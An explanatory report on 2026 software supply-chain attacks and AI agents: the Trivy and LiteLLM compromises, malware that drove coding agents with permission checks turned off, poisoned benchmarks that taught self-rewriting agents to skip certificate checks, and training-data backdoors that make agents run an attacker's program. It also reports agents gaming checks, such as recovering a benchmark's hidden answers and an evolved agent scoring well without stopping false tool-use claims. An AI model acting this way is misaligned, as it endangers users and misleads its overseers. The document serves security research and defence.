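In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain how they think the attack reached them. Their CI pipeline didn't specify a version of the Trivy scanner, so it could pick up a malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared an environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read those passwords, even though it had no role in publishing.

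LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes Trivy was the origin, and adds that someone may have compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. Both could be true, because a stolen publishing token would let an attacker act as the maintainer. The timing also fits a leak through Trivy, but LiteLLM has not identified the scan that leaked the password.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, an attacker uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, followed shortly by 1.82.8. Both contained a program that stole credentials. The attacker didn't need to alter LiteLLM's source code or use its build process, and the company found no malicious code in its main repository. People who installed LiteLLM from the repository were safe, as were users of its official Docker image, which specified exact versions of its dependencies.

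LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. At the package's average download rate, there would have been about 88,000 downloads in that time, though many would have been of older versions. The company advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package during a longer period, from 10:39 to 16:00, to check whether they received a malicious version.

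The longer period is safer to use. NHS Digital (2026), which issues security alerts for the English health service, puts the quarantine at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. The security company Integrity360 gives the same time and says the research company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48. If that is right, the malicious versions were still spreading after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had passed.

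A programming error exposed the attack, much as one did with Thompson's compiler. In Integrity360's account, the malware accidentally kept starting new copies of itself until FutureSearch's system crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion of the problem on GitHub. Somebody using the project owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". The attackers apparently controlled both the package and the page where users would have looked for a warning.

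Many of the people at risk had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Agent frameworks and MCP servers often depend on it, and an installer that looks for the latest version would have fetched the malicious one automatically. NHS Digital warned that the malware would start whenever anyone ran Python in the same environment, even if their program didn't use LiteLLM.

The malware looked for cloud passwords, server keys and other credentials, each of which could give the attackers access to another project. Aqua Security was already warning that attackers were using npm tokens stolen through Trivy to spread malware to more packages. An attack on one scanner can therefore reach people several steps away who have never heard of it. In Thompson's attack, the corrupted compiler had to copy itself into its successor. The attackers here could write new malware for each target, as long as each target yielded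 a credential for the next.

### When the agent is the means or the target

The suspicious Trivy extension from February instead tried to use an AI coding agent already on the developer's computer to find and send out sensitive information, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), an official vulnerability record. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) reports that it started various AI tools with a prompt written for this purpose. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of build tools, had similarly used Claude Code and two other agents, and had turned off the safeguards that normally make those agents ask for permission.

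These attacks combined a code link with an instructions link. The extension or package ran as ordinary code, but it left the search for secrets to an agent that the victim had installed, trusted and perhaps already given broad access. Security software might not flag the search, since a developer's coding agent routinely reads files and runs commands. However, the attacker depends on the agent's cooperation, and it might refuse.

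The attacker at Cline targeted the agent's own distribution. They left the program unchanged, but the same token would have let them publish a version of Cline with an altered harness. Once an agent's harness has been altered, it hardly matters how well the model resists planted instructions, because the harness controls what the model sees and which commands run. An attacker who controls the harness can therefore act without involving the model. Testing the model through its maker's own service would not reveal the altered harness.

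### How far the attacks got, and who noticed

Times in the last column are measured from the first malicious release or change, except for the February theft, where they are measured from the CI job that leaked the token.

| Case | Entry point | Links used | Reach | Who noticed, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 17 February 2026 | Probably an issue title that an AI triager read | Instructions, build state, credentials, code | About 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0 | StepSecurity's monitor, after 14 minutes; the maintainers replaced the release after almost 8 hours |
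| Trivy, 28 February 2026 | A stranger's pull request, which a CI job ran | Code, credentials | Trivy's repository, past releases and editor extension | The attacker announced it after 19 minutes |
| Trivy, 19 March 2026 | Credentials that still worked after the February theft | Credentials, code | Version 0.69.4, 83 version tags and the projects that used them | The Trivy team, after about 3 hours |
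| LiteLLM, 24 March 2026 | Probably the compromised Trivy scanner | Code, credentials | Two PyPI versions, available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM | FutureSearch, after 69 minutes according to Integrity360 |

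## Can a coding agent pass a flaw on to its own successors?

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether a coding agent that writes its own next version could pass on a flaw, much as Thompson's compiler did. Some agents picked up an insecure habit from a rigged set of test tasks and kept it for several generations after the researchers removed those tasks.

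As far as Roesner and Kohno know, nobody uses the agents they attacked to write production software. But the general approach is spreading. They note that Claude Code writes much of its own later versions, with human review. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes an agent that changes its own tools while it works on a task.

### Three agents that rewrite themselves

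All three agents improve in roughly the same way. The agent attempts a benchmark, a set of tasks with automatic scoring. It looks at the record of its attempts, proposes a change to itself, makes the change and tries again. It changes only its harness while the language model inside stays the same, though users can choose which model to plug in.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests the changes it makes to itself, whereas the theoretical machine it is partly named after would make a change only after proving it was an improvement. The DGM keeps an archive of earlier versions and usually builds on the high scorers, but occasionally builds on a low scorer in case it leads to something interesting. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) builds each new version from its best one so far. It mostly edits the written instructions for its coding component, and a committee of three language models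 reviews each proposed change first.

The third system, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is a successor to the DGM. It combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the main experiments, the system could change almost anything except how success was scored, which was defined by whoever wrote the benchmark.

### The poisoned benchmark

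In Roesner and Kohno's threat model, the attacker controls only the benchmark. The agent starts clean, and the attacker can't alter its harness or model. The attacker could publish a benchmark and wait for someone to use it, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known one.

The main experiments used a common security mistake, which is failing to check the certificate that a website presents to prove its identity over HTTPS. A program that skips this check still works normally, but anyone who can intercept the connection can pose as the site. The poisoned benchmark had five tasks that involved fetching something from a web server. The test servers had invalid certificates, so an agent could pass only by turning the check off. Turning it off is sometimes legitimate, for example with a company's internal server, so the tasks don't look malicious. A clean version of the benchmark was identical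 except that its servers had valid certificates.

The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten held-out tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public sites with valid certificates, and nothing in them hinted at skipping the certificate check.

| System | Model | Vulnerable solutions after the poisoned benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, with a changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs |
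| DGM, with a changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| DGM, with a changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in the only run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs |

In eight further runs with the clean benchmark, none of the agents produced a vulnerable solution to any held-out task. The flaw therefore came from the poisoned benchmark and not from the models' normal behavior.

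The DGM results need a large caveat because the attack did not work on the system as released. The original prompt tells the DGM to look for general improvements and avoid tools for particular tasks. Its makers wanted to keep it from specialising too much in the benchmark, but the instruction also happened to protect it from the attack. Roesner and Kohno rewrote the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable code, a change that an attacker in their threat model could not have made. They made no such change to SICA or Hyperagents.

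Even with the changed prompt, the attack worked on only one of the three models, Qwen. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that turned the certificate check off by default, but it never used the tool and wrote safe code by hand. Sonnet 4.5 tried to handle the certificate errors safely, and the one tool it built that could skip the check did so only on request. Qwen built unsafe tools in both runs and used them in 59 of its 60 solutions. In the remaining solution, it made the same mistake without using a tool.

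Sonnet 4.5 did much worse in the other two systems. In SICA, it wrote an instruction to provide a way to skip the check "when needed", then skipped the check on every held-out task. Good behaviour in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. Sonnet 4.5 dates from late 2025, and newer models might resist better, but Roesner and Kohno warn against relying on this. When a benchmark rewards a flaw, a more capable model may be better at getting the reward. In preliminary runs, only Sonnet 4.5 discovered that it could recover the benchmark's hidden answers, which contained the flaw, from the repository's history. The researchers closed this loophole before the main experiments.

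### Which flaws carry over

The habit also affected tasks that needed a connection only incidentally. Roesner and Kohno wrote five more tasks of this kind, including installing a package and finding a city's coordinates. Depending on the agent and the wording, 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions skipped the check but otherwise did what the task asked. The original agents never skipped it. A package installer with this flaw might accept a malicious file from anyone able to intercept its downloads.

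Two other familiar mistakes spread less reliably. One was failing to verify the signature on a web token, data that programs often use to confirm who is logged in. After evolving on a benchmark that encouraged this, the modified DGM made the mistake in 43 of 48 held-out solutions, Hyperagents in 35 and SICA in 15. The other was loading configuration files in an unsafe way. The modified DGM did this in all 30 solutions, while Hyperagents used a less dangerous but still risky method in 23 and SICA did so in 9.

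An invented backdoor was much harder to pass on. It made a program return all its records when a request contained a certain word. Even when the benchmark required the backdoor, it carried over to new tasks in only one run, on the modified DGM, where it appeared in 12 of 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents worked out why they were failing the benchmark but did not turn the backdoor into a general rule. The agents usually treated it as a quirk of the code they were working on.

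This limits what an attacker can do with the method. It works best with mistakes that the model has seen many times, and conventional security scanners can often recognise these, whereas Thompson's second password was known only to him. The poisoned benchmarks also contained only tasks designed to teach the flaw, and it's unclear whether a few such tasks hidden in a large, legitimate benchmark would have the same effect.

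### After the poisoned benchmark is gone

Roesner and Kohno next took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep evolving on different benchmarks. The table shows how many of 30 held-out solutions were vulnerable afterwards.

| Benchmark for further evolution | DGM, changed prompt (Qwen3.5-397B) | SICA (Qwen3.5-397B) | Hyperagents (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned benchmark again | 29 | 30 | 29 |
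| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark that penalised this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had no effect because a program that skips the certificate check still works when the certificate is valid, so including the check would not have raised the agents' scores.

The failure of the general security benchmark is more worrying. The benchmark was CWEval, an existing test that scores code for both function and security, and the researchers had added a task about certificates. To match the rest of the test, the task didn't mention HTTPS. Without that cue, the agent's bad habit often didn't appear, and it passed the task about half the time, so there was little pressure to change. The habit returned on the held-out tasks, which did show HTTPS addresses. A defender who saw only the benchmark score could have concluded that the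 agent was improving.

Only the last benchmark helped much, and the researchers built it knowing what the flaw was and which wording triggered it. Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version, which applied only when a task explicitly involved the kind of certificate in the poisoned benchmark. The modified DGM built a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one and still used it in 8 of the 30 solutions. Each system had only one agent, so the exact numbers could easily differ in another trial.

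### What the reviewers approved

SICA required three differently prompted reviewers to consider each change, which should have made it harder for a flaw to get through. In the Qwen runs, all three supported making the unsafe behaviour "universal and unconditional". They raised concerns about complexity and testing, but treated the missing security check as a way to pass the benchmark.

In the Sonnet 4.5 run, the agent proposing the changes called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested restricting it. The committee asked only for simpler guidance, and the unsafe instruction remained in the final version.

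Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to SICA, again using Qwen, and told it to veto any proposal that raised security issues. In the first generation it approved the change, reasoning that the unsafe setting was only for test environments and that strict checking would make the agent fail. Half of the resulting held-out solutions were vulnerable. In the second generation the reviewer objected that the proposal traded security for a better score, and asked the agent to try a verified connection first and fall back to an unverified one if that failed. Taken literally, that rule offers little protection, because an impostor's certificate would also fail the check and trigger the fallback. But the researchers found all the resulting held-out solutions safe.

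The extra reviewer helped, but two generations are limited evidence, and the reviewer started by accepting the attacker's premise that passing the benchmark mattered most. Roesner and Kohno suggest giving a security reviewer a veto that the harness enforces regardless of the benchmark score.

### How close this comes to Thompson's attack

Thompson's compiler inserted its backdoor every time it recognised the right source code. The attack on the agents could fail at several points, because the model had to write the flaw, turn it into a tool or instruction, keep that tool or instruction through later versions, and then apply it to new work. But the agents that completed every step were almost as consistent as the compiler.

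Thompson's backdoor was also invisible in the source code. The agents' flaws were short tools or a few lines of English in their harnesses, where anyone who read the current version could have found them. How much this helps depends on whether anybody reads the harness. An agent wrote these harnesses, and in SICA's case other language models reviewed them.

The largest difference is how the flaw reproduces. Thompson wrote a rule whose only purpose was to copy itself into the next compiler, while the agents' instructions contained no such rule. Each new version started from an older version's harness, and the flaw stayed because it raised the score or at least didn't lower it. Selection can preserve bad changes even without an attacker. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an attempt to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. One evolved version scored highly on the test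 for this without solving the problem. Such cases were more common when the agent could see the code that checked for false claims.

A flaw that survives by selection should be easier to remove than Thompson's compiler backdoor. Maintainers who find the bad instruction can delete it or return to the original harness, which wrote safe code in all these tests. Returning to it would lose the agent's later improvements but give them a clean starting point. Thompson's victims could not get one by restoring the source, because the backdoor was in the compiler binary. In an AI agent, the closest equivalent to that binary is the model, which stays in place when somebody replaces the harness. Roesner and Kohno used clean models throughout, so they did not test a flaw in the model.

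### Backdoors planted in training data

Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developers use smaller and more carefully chosen data to turn the model into an assistant or agent. An outsider has a much better chance of introducing a flaw during pretraining, so it matters whether post-training removes it.

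Early evidence suggested that later training often doesn't remove a planted flaw. The *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024 used fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) to add backdoors, which survived safety training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) moved the attack to pretraining. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. These models were chatbots, however, and could only produce text.

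Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have now done this with an agent that runs commands. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, again with 0.1% poisoned data, then trained them on clean data to act as command-line agents. The backdoor was designed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever it encountered a trigger. The attacker could change that program at any time without altering the model again.

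The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path would already exist on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything there. After all the clean training, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of requests even in the largest model.

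Normal testing would not have revealed the backdoor, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line tasks, and almost never issued the command without the trigger. The poison was also hard to recognise. Ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed it (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger).

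Hu and colleagues tested small models, and the malicious command was always the same. They did not show that an attacker could make a coding agent write subtle flaws suited to each project, which would be closer to Thompson's attack and much harder to catch. A fixed command has to run on somebody's machine, where a sandbox or a permission check can stop it.

### Getting the poison into the data

An attacker also has to get the poisoned text through a developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a comment posted on a public web page reaches the training data, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. In a large web crawl, 3.4% of pages had comment sections. About 72% of the comments placed there survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those then passed the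 usual filters. Multiplying the three gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds.

That is low for a single page, but an attacker can automate the posting. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights needed almost the same number of poisoned examples, even though the larger models trained on far more clean data. Graf and colleagues cite 250 documents as enough for a simple backdoor, which at their rate would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 documents, which would take about 1.9 million attempts at the same rate. At that dose, the rare-string trigger still worked on 1.4% of requests, though in a single training run. These estimates are rough because a short comment on someone else's page probably has less effect than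 a whole document written to poison a model.

The two teams found opposite effects of model size. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more vulnerable at every step. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, and found that larger models lost more of it in post-training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a vague preference behaves differently from a fixed response to a trigger. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend is a safe guide to those.

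### Backdoors in a model that somebody else supplies

Many companies skip pretraining and adapt a model that another organisation has released. The coding company Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens if the supplied model has a backdoor. In their tests, a certain comment in a project's code made the agent try to send a file of secrets to the attacker.

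The backdoor worked every time in the supplied models. The developer then fine-tuned them on clean examples of software work and trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% |
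| 7 billion weights, prepared by the attacker to resist retraining | 74% | 76% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed little of what was left, probably because clean tasks don't contain the trigger and so never penalise the response to it. Zhan and colleagues link the backdoor's survival to how strongly the model has learned it and whether ordinary training happens to push the model's weights in a direction that reinforces it. An attacker can optimise for both before releasing the model, which explains the last row.

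The threat is less convincing for the largest model, because adding the backdoor cut the share of test problems it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, a drop that a developer would probably notice. Zhan and colleagues did not avoid this damage, though a capable attacker might.

Other results suggest that retraining does not reliably remove backdoors. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor triggered by the length of the input still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was normal. *Malice in Agentland* (2026) tested agents with backdoors that leaked users' confidential information. None of the four models designed to catch bad behaviour stopped the leaks, nor did a defence that examines the weights.

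### Traits that pass through generated data

Developers often train new models on text or code generated by older ones. If the older model has a backdoor, the new one might inherit it. Training on the older model's output would then be the closest equivalent, at the level of model weights, to compiling a compiler with its predecessor.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that ordinary backdoors rarely spread this way. A backdoor affects only a narrow set of requests, which developers seldom make when generating training data, so fewer than 0.1% of the generated samples contained the poison. The researchers then designed poison that made the first model insert the malicious content into answers on unrelated subjects. Models trained on those answers became about as compromised as the first. Like Thompson's second rule, this poison is meant to reach the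 next generation, but it has to appear in the generated text, where somebody who knew what to look for could find it.

Some traits can pass between models through text that doesn't mention them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model was told to love owls and then wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the original model was fine-tuned on 10,000 of these outputs. The student named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect, which the paper calls *subliminal learning*, also occurred when the teacher wrote short pieces of code.

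Students also picked up worse traits. Another teacher had become broadly hostile after fine-tuning on insecure code. About 10% of the answers its student gave to neutral questions were harmful or antisocial, even though the researchers had removed numbers with unpleasant associations from the teacher's output. The figure was about 8% when the teacher instead wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and a filter kept only correct, harmless-looking ones. It was below 1% for students of normal teachers. The tests did not measure whether the students also wrote insecure code.

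The effect depends on the two models starting from the same or closely matched weights. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose one of two identical models takes a small training step that makes it better at some goal. If the other then takes a small step towards imitating it, on any material, its weights will almost always shift partly in the same direction, so it also gets slightly better at that goal. The condition is less restrictive than it sounds, because successive versions of a company's model may well share a starting point.

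Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, found that faithful paraphrases can also carry a preference, raising it by up to 19 percentage points. This happened even when the paraphrased text expressed dislike of the animal in question. It's unclear how widely the effect applies. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, models that developers train in full may be less exposed. The theorem does not depend on LoRA, but it covers only a single small training step and gives little indication of how large the effect is in practice.

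Nobody has yet shown that a working backdoor in a coding agent can spread subliminally. If one could, reading or filtering the training data would not be enough to stop it. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety evaluations also examine where a model and its training data came from.

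## What do provenance records and independent rebuilds prove?

Someone who installs a package usually can't tell whether it matches the source code in the project's repository. There are two main ways to check. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source, build system and process produced an artifact. An independent rebuild repeats the build elsewhere and compares the results. Either can give good evidence that an artifact came from a particular source, but not that the source is safe.

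### Signatures, attestations and trusted publishing

A signature shows only that a file hasn't changed since signing, while an attestation also records how the file was made. On npm, it names the repository, the commit (a saved state of the source code) and the workflow that produced the package.

The build platform supplies these details, so a maintainer can't simply enter their own. A CI job on GitHub can use the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard to request a short-lived token that identifies the job's repository and workflow. The job sends this token to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a certificate that it uses to sign the attestation.

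*Trusted publishing* uses the same kind of token in place of a publishing password. Maintainers tell the registry which repository and workflow may publish their package, and the registry accepts an upload if the job's token matches. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that a package can now have several of these configurations. Until then, projects with separate workflows for stable and experimental releases sometimes kept a long-lived token, like the one stolen from Cline, for one of the workflows.

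The SLSA framework grades builds by how far users can rely on their provenance. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2, which npm's built-in provenance meets, requires a hosted build platform and provenance that users can authenticate. Level 3 adds isolation, so no build may plant false entries in another build's cache, read the platform's secrets or influence a later build's environment (SLSA, 2026).

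At Level 2, users have to trust everyone who can influence the job, because code running inside it may be able to access the signing identity. At Level 3, they trust the platform instead. On GitHub, projects currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users must also trust whoever controls that workflow.

| Check | What a pass shows | What has to be sound |
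|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file hasn't changed since signing | The signing key |
| Trusted publishing | The upload used the identity of an authorised job | The job, and the registry's rule for matching it |
| Level 2 attestation | The named platform ran the named workflow from the named repository | The platform, and everyone who can influence the job |
| Level 3 attestation | The same, without interference from other builds | The platform, and any shared workflow |

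Even Level 2 stops some attacks, because an impostor who registers a package with a convincing name can't produce an attestation from the real project's repository.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious artifacts under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They planted altered files in a cache that the release job later used, as attackers probably also did at Cline. Code from the cache then took the job's identity token and used it to publish the artifacts. According to SLSA, the build platform didn't meet Level 3, contrary to several reports that the packages had valid Level 3 attestations. SLSA also says that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the cache attack.

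Users who checked for the expected repository, workflow and build platform would have found all three. Unusually, both publishing runs had failed, because the project's tests caught a problem after the stolen token was already in use. Standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded.

Level 3 would have helped less in August 2026, when an attacker published malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, a package that writes code for calling web services. The package had 671,000 downloads a month, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026). A particular comment on a pull request started the package's release workflow. Sharma (2026) reports in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that the workflow checked the text of the comment but not who had written it. The workflow then fetched the pull request's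 code and installed its dependencies in a job that could request a publishing identity, so anyone with a GitHub account could run code in the release job.

An outsider did this on 28 August and published ten malicious versions without stealing a password. Eight looked like stable releases and appeared within about 20 minutes. One was 5.7 MB, while the version before it was 42 KB. The cloud security company Wiz (2026) estimates that the malicious releases were available for about three hours.

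Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten compromised releases had valid provenance. The attestations correctly identified GitHub's build service and the project's release workflow, but attestations have no field for whether a maintainer wanted the release.

A Level 3 platform would probably have stopped only part of the attack. The attacker used the job's identity to publish versions with numbers of their choice, which should be impossible if the build steps can't reach that identity. However, the other two malicious versions were experimental releases built from pull requests, which the workflow was designed to publish. Even a perfectly isolated platform would have built the attacker's code and signed an accurate provenance record for it.

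Given these cases, a missing attestation is more informative than a valid one. StepSecurity grew suspicious of the Cline release partly because it had no attestation. But attackers now often publish through a project's own workflow, which generates the attestation automatically. Mascellino (2026) reported another example in September in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

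The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, considers it safest for many projects to publish from a maintainer's own computer with a strong login, because a CI pipeline has more hidden parts that can go wrong. This works best for a small team with clean computers. A coding agent on a maintainer's laptop can often use much of the maintainer's access, so the advice may replace one risky tool in the release process with another. Users also lose the build platform's record of which source went into the package.

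### Failures in the checks themselves

Even a sound workflow offers little protection if the registry checks the wrong identifier. Bloom Security, a security company, discovered that npm's trusted publishing recognised a repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Names can become available for reuse when a project moves or an account closes. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned name could publish the packages that still trusted it. An attacker could presumably also have obtained valid provenance, since it would have shown the expected name.

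The affected packages had more than 10 million downloads between them. Adebayo (2026) says in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), publishing rules that npm hasn't validated now expire after 48 hours.

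Bloom also measured how often AI agents install packages at large companies, and counted about 70 a month on a typical computer and up to 350 on a developer's machine. Bloom says it blocked one customer's agent from installing an affected package, though that doesn't mean anyone had tampered with the package. Few people would look up the ownership history of 350 repositories a month, so in practice agents and their users rely on the registry to track ownership correctly.

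Plugin4Shell, another flaw disclosed in September 2026, affected the agents' own plugins. Plugin marketplaces often *pin* a plugin by recording the fingerprint of the commit that somebody reviewed. Pinning protected some projects during the Trivy attack, but it works only if the installer checks the code it receives against the fingerprint.

*Plugin4Shell*, a report by AIR, the security company that found the flaw, states that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit without checking that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report a successful pinned installation. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so the attacker could replace a harmless plugin without the user doing anything.

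The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which is plausible. AIR's earlier research involved takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills, another kind of add-on for agents. Trent (2026) says in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, while Microsoft had no fix for Copilot itself when AIR published. Google retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it.

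### Repeating the build

A rebuild doesn't depend on the word of the original build platform. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, write the claim behind it as:

src₁ = src₂ ⇒ build₁(src₁) = build₂(src₂)

Two builds of the same source should produce the same artifact, even when different people run them on different machines. If the published and rebuilt artifacts differ, either the sources differed or something changed the result of one build, such as an attacker or the system clock. If they match, anyone who tampered with the published build must also have affected the rebuild in the same way. A match is therefore strong evidence that the published build wasn't tampered with, as long as the rebuilder's machine and tools are clean. If several rebuilders all get a match, only one of them needs a clean machine and tools.

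Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons. Build tools often write the current time or the path of the folder they ran in into the artifact. They may also add files in whatever order the disk returns them. Developers can remove most of this variation, for example by making every tool use the same fixed time.

Changes in the tools are harder to control. If a project doesn't specify exact tool versions, a rebuild a month later may use newer ones. For example, the developers of the Python package tidesurf built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C. A later rebuild used version 3.2.6 and produced different C files from the same source.

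*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *reproducible* builds from *verifiable* ones. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions gets an identical artifact. It is verifiable if an outsider who starts with only the published artifact can find out which source, environment and instructions produced it. A project's build might be reproducible even though no outsider can check it, because outsiders don't know which commit and commands produced the release.

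Linux distributions such as Debian largely avoid this problem because they build packages on their own machines and keep records. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build their packages wherever they like and upload the result.

### How many packages can outsiders verify?

Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that tries to rebuild packages from source at scale. It looks for the source commit in the package's provenance or embedded metadata. If it doesn't find one there, it tries version tags, then commits made around the upload date, and finally the last commit before the upload. It reconstructs the build environment as well as it can and runs the registry's standard build commands. It doesn't rerun the project's own workflow because an attacker might have altered it.

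The program then compares the two artifacts at several levels (unrelated to SLSA's):

| Level | What may differ |
|---|---|
| L1 | Nothing |
| L2 | Details of the archive, such as timestamps, file order and compression |
| L3 | Also content that doesn't run, such as documentation and generated metadata |
| L4 | Also code, if the difference doesn't affect what the program does |

The researchers counted L1 to L3 as verified. They left out L4 because no method can reliably establish it for every package.

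Of the 34,005 packages tested, 18,000 had no provenance. The table shows the results for those 18,000. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

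Rust does best partly because its packages normally record the commit they came from. The true rates for whole registries are probably lower, since the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of packages, depending on the registry. But a better rebuilding program would verify more of the packages that do have a link.

Packages with provenance did much better. On npm, 72.4% of their rebuilds completed, and 73.2% of those matched. Projects that publish provenance seem to be easier to verify mainly because they build their releases more carefully. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages without using the provenance, the results hardly changed. Using provenance raised the rate by 3.6 percentage points on PyPI, 1.5 on npm and 0.8 on Crates.io, and slightly lowered the rate on RubyGems.

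Provenance can lead a rebuilder to the wrong source. Some workflows start from one commit, make a second that updates the version number, and publish the result. The attestation may name only the first commit. Dietrich and White found this with the package freezegun, where a rebuilding tool followed the attestation for version 1.5.2 and produced version 1.5.1.

Solarin and colleagues examined 134 packages that had provenance but didn't match exactly, and found 185 causes. Of these, 47 were different versions of tools or dependencies, 38 were changes that the CI job made to the source, and 28 were files that only the CI job generated. The researchers used a coding agent for much of this work, but accepted its explanations only if fixing the supposed cause made the two artifacts more similar. This test made the agent's reasoning matter less, though a fix that helps may leave other causes unaddressed.

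Rerunning the original workflow would seem an obvious solution. The researchers tried it on 210 packages, and it improved the result for five.

Whether an independent rebuild matches the published package depends more on how the project builds it than on the package's size or popularity. Python packages that include compiled code match far less often than those written purely in Python, because the result depends on the compiler and its settings. Some current Python packaging tools give consistent results almost automatically, so a project may be able to greatly improve its chances of a match by switching tools.

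### Google's rebuilder and the PyPI results

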